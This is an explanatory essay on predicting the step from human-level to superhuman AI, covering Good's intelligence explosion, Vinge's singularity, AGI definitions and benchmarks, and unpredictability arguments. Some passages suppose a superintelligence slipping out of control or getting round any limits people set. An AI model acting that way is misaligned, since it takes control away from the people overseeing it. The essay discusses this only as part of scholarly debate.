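# Can the step from human-level to superhuman AI be predicted, and can such predictions be checked?

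## What is being predicted: human-level AI, superhuman AI and the step between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work for which people need intelligence. Since the 1960s, some people in and around the field have predicted that machines will match people at such work and then surpass them. Human-level AI performs about as well as people across most intellectual work. Superhuman AI outperforms the best people in most of it. Superintelligence is the far end of the superhuman range and greatly exceeds people in virtually all intellectual fields. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for human-level AI and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for superintelligence, but they set different thresholds for these terms.

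People make separate predictions about the step from human-level to superhuman AI because designing AI is intellectual work. A machine that did this work well could help build its successor, so people who expect human-level AI often expect superhuman AI to follow soon.

### Good's argument and Vinge's thesis

The British statistician I. J. Good gave this reasoning its best-known form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The argument then takes four steps:

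1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore surpass every human designer of machines.
3. It could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

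The second step follows from the definition. The third needs an extra premise, that better designs exist and that a designer somewhat better than people can find them. The fourth needs more still, because a machine can improve its successor without setting off an explosion. A calculation that goes back to the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff, and that Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats, makes the point clear. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI researchers running on those same computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years, and on paper speed grows without limit within that time. Now let each doubling take twice as much research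 as the one before. The extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel, and a doubling arrives every two years for ever. AI is improving AI in both cases, but only the first is an explosion. (Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a literal infinity in any case.)

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the singularity, the point at which superhuman intelligence appears and existing models of the future must be discarded. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word for a coming break in human history, but Vinge thought he had ordinary technical progress in mind.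 Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, because without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

Vinge also distinguished two ways of being superhuman. A mind like ours that ran much faster would have "weak superhumanity", while "strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. He illustrated this with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might never produce one human insight even after a thousand years of dog thoughts. The distinction matters for Solomonoff's calculation, which is about speed alone. Hutter accordingly distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an "intelligence explosion". Evidence for faster computers is not automatically evidence for better thinking.

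### Four predictions that often travel together

"Superhuman AI is coming" can mean that it will arrive at all, that it will arrive by some date, that it will arrive by some particular route, or that the world will be a certain way afterwards. These are separate predictions, and the early authors were more confident in some than in others.

Whether machine intelligence will reach a given level and when it will do so are separate predictions, and Good (1962) made both in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling below that of gifted people, and offered 1978 as the date, "for what it is worth". Three years later, Good called arrival within the twentieth century "more probable than not". Good still expected it to happen, but the date had moved by up to two decades.

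A forecaster can also be firmer about the date than about the route. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. But he listed four ways it might come: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. His prediction could therefore come true without superhuman AI, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI. Having several routes made him more confident, because if one failed, the others would remain open. More recent lists are narrower. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, discusses four pathways that all run through AI: larger versions of existing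 systems, new technical paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Several of these may happen at the same time.

A view about how the first superhuman machine will be built also doesn't settle what comes after it. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but of the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity and had "only analogies" to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. Hutter expects society near a singularity to become incomprehensible to present-day people, but he thinks that some general aspects may be predictable. One of his examples, which hardly depends on how the first superhuman machine was built, is that if computers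 expanded by turning more and more matter into hardware, they would soon compete with people for resources.

### Why "human-level" is not a single point

Good's 1962 essay suggests that human-level intelligence covers a narrow range. He wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. On this view, a machine would pass ordinary people and geniuses in quick succession, and there would be a single moment at which it reached human level.

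AI systems have not developed in this way. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate. Even general systems have uneven abilities, which researchers call "jagged", with some far above the human average and others below it.

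*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating the share of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might fall below the human median in one or more faculties, exceed the median in all ten, or reach the 99th percentile in all ten. "Human-level" could reasonably describe either of the last two results, and AI may reach the second of them years after the first.

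If a system must pass the human median in every faculty to count as human-level, it gets there only when its weakest faculty passes, and by then its stronger faculties may have been above the median for years. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they likewise conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks. Part of the step to superhuman AI would therefore have happened before AI counted as human-level.

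Which humans the AI is compared with matters as much. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, across ten domains from a standard psychological model of human abilities. On its scale, where 100% is AGI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that high scores elsewhere cannot make up for such a gap, because the standard requires matching humans across the full range of abilities. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher standard for ASI, which must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

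The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a test for each of the two that matter most here. A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research and development. Using only a small share of a present-day AI company's computing power, it would have to do all the coding and match the "research taste" of a staff in which every researcher was as good as the company's best. Research taste means skill in choosing research directions and in selecting and learning from experiments. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

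Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses people at everything, but the feedback loop requires a machine that surpasses them only at designing AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher would meet that requirement and might still be poor at other jobs. If so, the step towards superintelligence could begin before human-level AI exists by the broader definitions.

A model's results can differ widely between tests. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests are not on the same scale, so a comparison with people is more informative. ARC-AGI-3 allows such a comparison by placing a system in unfamiliar game-like environments,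 where it must work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. In May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the same test.

AI agents still fail most of the paid freelance projects they are tested on. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of these projects that agents can complete to a professional standard. The best agent in July 2026, running Anthropic's model Fable 5, completed 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began less than eight months earlier. The 15.8% figure is far below the 95% in the test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, although the two are not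 directly comparable because the index counts projects and the test counts jobs.

It is also unclear what counts as one system. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like judging a person more intelligent for having a calculator. The AGI Society makes the related point that an achievement may be credited to AI as a field but not to the particular model that someone is calling AGI. Its example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a proposed solution in September and said that an unreleased, more capable model had generated the proof, while GPT-6 Astra was used to formalise and verify it.

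People therefore disagree about whether AGI has already been reached. After the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first language models, whereas Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks they still need far too much data and computing power to qualify. Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Yet a machine that could do the first should be able to do nearly all of the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario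 Analysis* (2026) concludes that much of the apparent disagreement over AGI dates comes from people defining AGI differently.

### Verified, falsified, unresolved

A prediction is verified when the predicted event happens as described. It is false once the event can no longer happen that way, usually because a deadline has passed. Until one of these occurs, the prediction is unresolved. Forecasters call it resolution when a question is settled as true or false by a stated test.

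A prediction without a deadline can be confirmed but never refuted. Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. The arrival of superhuman intelligence would verify that sentence, but no number of uneventful years could refute it. His window of 2005 to 2030 is more informative because it could prove wrong. The end of 2030 will settle it, provided that people can agree on whether superhuman intelligence has arrived. "AGI has arrived" is hard to check because people don't agree on what would count. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage offered a better test. They proposed ten quite different tasks and said that success on eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The AI Futures Project's 95% test is also explicit, but it depends on what an AI could do if someone placed it in today's economy with three months to prepare. Nobody is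 likely to run that experiment, so deciding whether an AI had passed would still take some judgement.

Many forecasts also carry a condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, says that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies did impose such a slowdown, and 2027 passed without such a system, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have held.

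The word "probably" makes a prediction harder to check, because a single outcome cannot refute a stated probability unless it was zero or one. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance was not necessarily wrong if it rains. Similarly, the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but that alone does not prove that Good was wrong in 1965 to call one "more probable than not".

A single outcome can still be strong evidence, as the AI Futures Project's experience in November 2026 shows. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given a speed-up of that size by November a chance of under 4%. Suppose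 a rival model had given it a 40% chance, and an observer had thought the original model four times as likely to be right. Bayes's rule multiplies those 4 to 1 odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.04 to 0.40, which gives odds of 2 to 5. The observer's confidence in the original model falls from 80% to about 29%. Lifland and colleagues also treated the outcome as evidence against their model and looked for its faults. However, the outcome was itself an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration, and a value near the bottom of that range would have been much weaker evidence against the model.

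Testing a forecaster's probabilities requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Superhuman AI can arrive for the first time only once, so the evidence about a forecaster's calibration has to come from other questions.

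## The view that nothing can be known beyond superhuman AI

Vinge was confident that superhuman AI would arrive, but he thought nobody could know what the world would be like afterwards. In his 1993 essay, he described how writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set such stories millions of years ahead, but now, even with their most careful extrapolations, they reached something unknowable in the near future. He was blunter in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for the magazine *Wired* (Kelly, 1995), where he explained that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He meant this only of the world after superhuman intelligence, and he gave a range of dates for its arrival and a list of symptoms that would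 show it was approaching.

The best reason for taking this literally is that forecasters rely on what they know about humans, such as that buyers respond to prices, rulers want to keep power and people try not to die. They assume that the future will contain similar creatures. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. It might then be unclear what "one person", "self-interest" or "death" meant for them, and forecasters would lack the concepts to describe them, as well as data. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) also quotes a historical argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. A gap in intelligence as well as knowledge should make prediction even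 harder.

Vinge's favourite comparison was between Mark Twain and a goldfish. He said that if a time machine brought Twain into the twenty-first century, Twain would understand the modern world after a day or two of explanation, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. In this comparison, earlier inventions left people in Twain's position, surprised but able to catch up, while superhuman intelligence would leave them in the goldfish's. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge used the goldfish comparison again and placed himself more firmly on the side of the "event horizon" than most people. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which an outsider can see nothing, and the online forum LessWrong uses the term for the view that nothing can be known beyond superhuman AI.

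Both halves of the comparison are about understanding, which is different from prediction. Twain could have learned about the present quickly, but he could not have predicted it in 1900. A creature can also predict something that it doesn't understand, as Finney (1998), a contributor to an email debate about Vinge's idea, argued using insects. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it avoids large animals, and this rule works on people too. Lice and fleas have long thrived in human company. Finney suggested that people might likewise foresee simple things about superhuman minds without grasping their thoughts. If he was right, the animal comparison doesn't support total unpredictability, though this offers little reassurance, since the butterfly's rule can't warn it that people are about to drain its meadow.

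### The 1998 debate

Finney was writing in a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson, who complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one part of it. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, including Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec, neither of whom took part. Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Most people Vinge had met doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human being. He noticed that these commentators mostly accepted that but doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

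The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims that people combined under the word "singularity". "Verticality" was the claim that technological progress will become extremely fast, "Superintelligence" that people will create superhuman AI, and "Unpredictability" that there is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but each could be true without the others. For example, superhuman AI could change the world gradually, and rapid progress could go in a foreseeable direction. Evidence that AI is approaching or passing human performance therefore supports Superintelligence but does not by itself support Unpredictability. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because this discouraged them from thinking further.

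He also made the practical objection that if nothing can be known about the world after superhuman AI, nobody has a reason to try to make that world a good one. In decision theory, the expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. Someone who knows nothing about how present actions affect the later world has no grounds for giving any outcome a higher probability under one action than under another. Every action, whether careful or reckless, then has the same expected value.

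This doesn't prove that Unpredictability is false, since an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. A defender can also deny that the conclusion follows. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does this, arguing that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions we cannot now conceive, expect profound changes, and decide to act before such beings exist, all without knowing what the changes will be. That position is reasonable, but it abandons the claim that we are totally ignorant, because acting early makes sense only if we believe it makes a better outcome more likely. The belief can be very weak: if some precaution raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, it might be well worth taking, though the person who took it would still know almost nothing about the future. Vinge took a similar view in his reply to the commentators. He wrote that a slow transition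 would be much safer than a fast one, and that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death, so he must have thought that such speculation could get something right.

Bostrom also made predictions about a world with superhuman AI. He expected ordinary economic reasoning to apply to some of what agents did there if many independent ones competed. He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in a growing sphere whose edge moved at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had told Kelly that other civilisations might have become so strange that nobody can interact with them, which would explain why we see no sign of them. Astronomical observations provide some evidence about both claims. Astronomers have seen no such spheres, perhaps because no civilisation near enough has got that far, or because those that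 have behave differently. The evidence does not decide between these explanations, and by 1998 Vinge himself thought that self-destruction explained the silence better than the singularity did. But the evidence still bears on what superhuman civilisations do, which would be impossible if nothing could be known about them.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that an event can be predictable without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. On this account, predicting means giving different probabilities to different possible futures, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could do this usefully for a world with dominant AI.

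Nielsen's standard is easy to meet, because anyone can make up unequal probabilities. The odds on Clinton rested on polls, and pollsters had a record that others could check, whereas nobody has a record of forecasting worlds that contain superhuman AI. A sceptic who therefore treats all outcomes as equally likely still has to choose how to divide them up, and the probabilities depend on that choice. If the possibilities are that humanity survives and that it dies out, each gets a half. If survival is divided into survival with control over human affairs and survival without it, there are three possibilities, and the chance of survival rises to two-thirds. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer either division, and so couldn't arrive at a neutral set of probabilities. Anyone who has to make a decision will need to use some knowledge, however poor.

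Nielsen's stronger examples were things that no AI could do, however intelligent it was. Special relativity implies that faster-than-light signals would let people send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. In 1982 physicists proved, using only facts familiar since the 1920s, that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. Existing theories may imply further limits. Nielsen admitted that such limits are arguably not the interesting part, and he was not sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. His examples refute the claim that nothing can be known, but they do not answer most of the questions people have about superhuman AI.

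Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison, arguing that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans can form general concepts and express them in language, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems and more restricted ones. A person might be too slow to follow everything a superhuman mind was thinking and still understand what sort of mind it was. Groups can understand more than individuals, and they already manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson concluded that the view ahead fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall. He asked Vinge to disown the word "unknowable", which he thought had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about the subject.

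If Hanson is right about general understanding, people could learn about a superhuman mind once it existed, or once somebody explained it to them. That leaves us in the position of Twain, who could not have predicted the twenty-first century. The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that prediction stops at one particular point. If understanding declines gradually as minds become more capable and more remote, there is no reason for prediction to fail completely just above the human level.

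Vinge conceded a good deal. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He explained that he had chosen the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, which does not imply that every description fails. He had no "killer argument" in reply to Hanson's point about general understanding, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, and would base its decisions on an extraordinarily good "intuition" working beneath it. He thought human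 beings are already a little like this, since most of what happens in our minds is not conscious.

Hanson was mostly satisfied, and on 7 September he moved the argument to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard for us to imagine if they kept improving their technology for another billion years. He asked why Vinge suggested that this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. On 16 September Vinge repeated his two points and added that they left the form of the later world completely open. Hanson replied that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman intelligence, and he gave up trying to have a focused debate.

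Vinge later returned to the stronger claim. After leaving academia, he told Blaschke in an interview that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. By 2008 he had qualified this, telling Orban that his claims might be right but not matter, because people might become more intelligent themselves during the transition. He recalled that Moravec had told him much the same in 1982. Moravec thought that anyone who took part would find the change smooth and intelligible, and he intended to take part. On this version, the future is unknowable only to people who stay as they are. This doesn't help anyone who has to decide now whether to build superhuman AI, though it may reassure people who live through the transition.

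### Does predicting a mind require being as intelligent?

Vinge's strong claim rested on analogy and intuition. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its ultimate goals. The proof, as Yampolskiy gives it, has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
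2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The proof shows only that there is at least one decision by a superintelligence that a person cannot predict. Someone who could predict all of its decisions, in every situation, would be able to do whatever it could do, but someone who could predict only some of them would not. For example, a child can predict that a superintelligence trying to give the right answer will say four when asked for the sum of two and two, and this doesn't make the child superintelligent. The proof is consistent with a forecaster getting 999 out of every 1,000 decisions right.

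But the decisions that forecasters failed to predict might be the ones that mattered most. A superintelligence would differ from us where its intelligence gave it an advantage, for instance by inventing something no person had thought of. A forecaster could score very well on average and miss exactly these cases. The proof does not establish that the unpredicted decisions would be the most important ones, but that possibility is the best reason to take the result seriously.

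The second step also requires "predict" to mean "predict in useful time and by one's own judgement". Otherwise there is a counterexample. A clerk with a complete copy of the superintelligence's program and all its inputs could work through the calculations by hand over millions of years. If the program involved no chance, the clerk would predict every decision correctly without being intelligent enough to think of any of them. With the narrower meaning of "predict", the conclusion is true, but it follows almost directly from what we mean by a better thinker.

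Yampolskiy accepts most of these limits. He writes that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than random, and he treats it as a matter of degree. He proposes measuring it by Bayesian surprise, the difference between observers' beliefs before and after they see an action. His rule of thumb is that surprise increases in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He offers no measurements to support the rule, and it cannot hold for every kind of prediction. LessWrong points out that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's goals could also predict that it would probably achieve them, much as one can expect a chess master to beat a beginner without knowing the moves.

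Yampolskiy infers that AI can be made safer but never completely safe, which goes further than his proof supports. One can guarantee that something will not happen without knowing what will happen instead. A bank that limits each cash machine withdrawal to £500 knows that no customer will take out more at once, even though it doesn't know how much the next customer will want. A superintelligence might find a way round any limit that people set, and Vinge thought it would. One would have to examine the particular limit to settle whether it could, because the impossibility of predicting every action doesn't settle this.

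### Popper on future knowledge

An older argument makes no assumption about minds that are better than ours. The philosopher Karl Popper gave it in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which came out as a book in 1957. His target was historicism, the view that social science should discover the laws of history and use them to predict its course. The argument runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
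2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of historical development that serves as a basis for prediction, as a theory in physics does.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The first premise is hard to deny, so the argument depends mainly on the second. Popper defended it by saying that if knowledge grows, we cannot anticipate today what we will only know tomorrow. He also believed he could prove that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

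The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the second premise in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that the wheel is no longer a future invention, because anyone who can predict a new idea in full already has it.

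Superhuman AI would strengthen Popper's first premise. If machines did most of the research, knowledge would probably grow faster, and its growth would affect history even more than it does now. This makes Popper's argument a better case for unpredictability than the goldfish analogy. Even if superhuman minds were quite easy to understand, they would act on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and we cannot work out the consequences of those discoveries.

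But the problem for MacIntyre's forecaster came from describing the wheel. The forecaster could instead have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. A person can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. "Someone will build a machine that outperforms the best people in most intellectual work" is a prediction of this kind. This leaves open whether anyone can have good reason to believe such a prediction before the invention exists.

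In mathematics, a person can sometimes foresee a solution without having it. If *p* is a prime number, and *a* is a whole number that *p* doesn't divide, then *a* to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. If *p* is 15 and *a* is 2, the calculation gives 2 to the power 14, or 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. This shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. The same test works on numbers hundreds of digits long. If a number fails it, we know that the number has smaller factors, and that a computer which tries every possible divisor will eventually find them.

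Predicting when the solution will come is much harder. In 1977 *Scientific American* published a 129-digit number and challenged its readers to find the two factors. Such a task seemed likely to take many quadrillions of years with the best method and the fastest computers of the time. A team with hundreds of volunteers finished it in 1994, using a method that nobody had known in 1977. The factors were always known to exist, but the time estimate assumed the methods and machines of 1977. Improvements in both made it obsolete, as one would expect from Popper's second premise.

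Superhuman AI is an imperfect parallel because nobody has proved that it can be built. Human brains show that matter can produce human-level intelligence, but there is no working example of strongly superhuman intelligence, only arguments that it is possible. Anyone who predicts it confidently needs a reason to accept the extra premise in Good's argument, that better designs exist and can be found. Popper's argument doesn't rule out finding such a reason. It is a stronger objection to predicting the route, which requires ideas that nobody has had, and to predicting dates that depend on when someone will have those ideas.

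Popper accepted some kinds of social prediction. He thought that economists, for example, could test a theory by predicting that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. Someone who accepts his whole argument can therefore still try to predict what would happen to wages if machines did most work for less than it costs to feed a worker. New knowledge could upset this prediction by changing the conditions it depends on.

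### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Because AI systems are computer programs, results about what programs can and cannot predict seem to apply to them directly. Yampolskiy cites two such results. One is Rice's theorem, which concerns behaviour that some programs show and others do not, such as printing a particular word. The theorem shows that no general method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will behave in that way.

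No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "yes". If one existed, we could take any program, P, and write a second program, Q, that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints "yes". Q would print "yes" if P finishes and never do so otherwise, so applying the checker to Q would tell us whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can find this out for every program.

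The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not make any particular program unpredictable. A program whose only instruction is to print "no" will obviously never print "yes". A harder case is a program that searches for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and a power *n* greater than 2, such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, and prints "yes" if it finds them. For more than three centuries, nobody could have said for certain whether it would ever print "yes". Then, in the 1990s, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, which means that it never will. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out only a general method.

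An argument that nobody can predict a particular AI system must therefore rely on facts about that system. There may well be many such facts, since a neural network with billions of numerical settings is much harder to analyse than a short program written to be easy to check. But this difficulty comes from how people currently build AI, and they could build it differently or learn to analyse it better. Rice's theorem applies equally to the programs that run lifts and payrolls, whose behaviour people predict every day, so it cannot explain why superhuman AI would be especially hard to predict.

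The second result is computational irreducibility, a term used by the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. As Yampolskiy summarises it, nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. There is no shortcut like the formula astronomers use to calculate the date of an eclipse without following every orbit of the Moon in between. One can still run the program, or a copy of it, and watch. That works less well for AI than for a closed calculation, because an AI system's behaviour depends on what it encounters, and testers can include only the situations they thought of. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who observe that some behaviours of complex AI agents appear only when the agents interact with the world and with one another.

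Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists have found undecidability outside computers, in collections of quantum particles and in swirling ocean currents. It describes undecidability as a third obstacle to prediction in physics, after quantum mechanics and chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in knowledge of the present grow into large errors about the future, which perfect knowledge would prevent. Where a system is undecidable, some questions about its future would remain unanswered even if we knew its present perfectly.

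A system whose behaviour is undecidable or irreducible in one respect can still be predictable in another. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In some of these systems, nobody can predict the individual cells without running every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, ignored the small-scale detail, and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks would follow. They found that some irreducible systems become predictable at this coarser level. Engineers do something similar when they calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Nobody has yet found a comparable rule for a society that contains superhuman AI, and the mathematics neither guarantees that one exists nor rules it out.

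## The view that results can be predicted even when actions cannot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, thinks that intelligence can make a result predictable because an intelligent agent chooses whatever steps will achieve its goal. This differs from the pressure of a gas, which engineers can calculate because the random motions of its molecules average out. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through unfamiliar streets. He can't predict any of the turns, but he expects to arrive. If the friend had lived in another part of the city, the turns would all have been different, but Yudkowsky would have been just as confident of arriving.

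### Moves and results in chess

The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI, names this state of mind after Vinge. When people think about an agent more intelligent than themselves, they become less sure exactly what it will do but more sure what the result will be. Despite the name, the idea conflicts with Vinge's stronger claim, because someone in this state still knows something about a superior mind.

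The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict all its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had written it to do so. Suppose an observer gives a probability to each of its possible moves. In a position with 20 legal moves, someone who knows no chess might give each 5%. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer would give the same probabilities for either player's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a good move that the observer missed if Deep Blue does. The observer knows that Deep Blue picks moves because they lead to victory, and the move probabilities don't include this information.

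The idea fails in very simple games. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses can name the best moves in advance, and a more intelligent player could not improve on them.

Chess ratings show how precise a forecast of results can be. Chess organisations rank players with the Elo system, in which the expected score of a player with a lead of D rating points is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

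where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With no lead, the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the player with the 400-point lead can expect about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula contains no information about moves, and nobody could use it to name even one.

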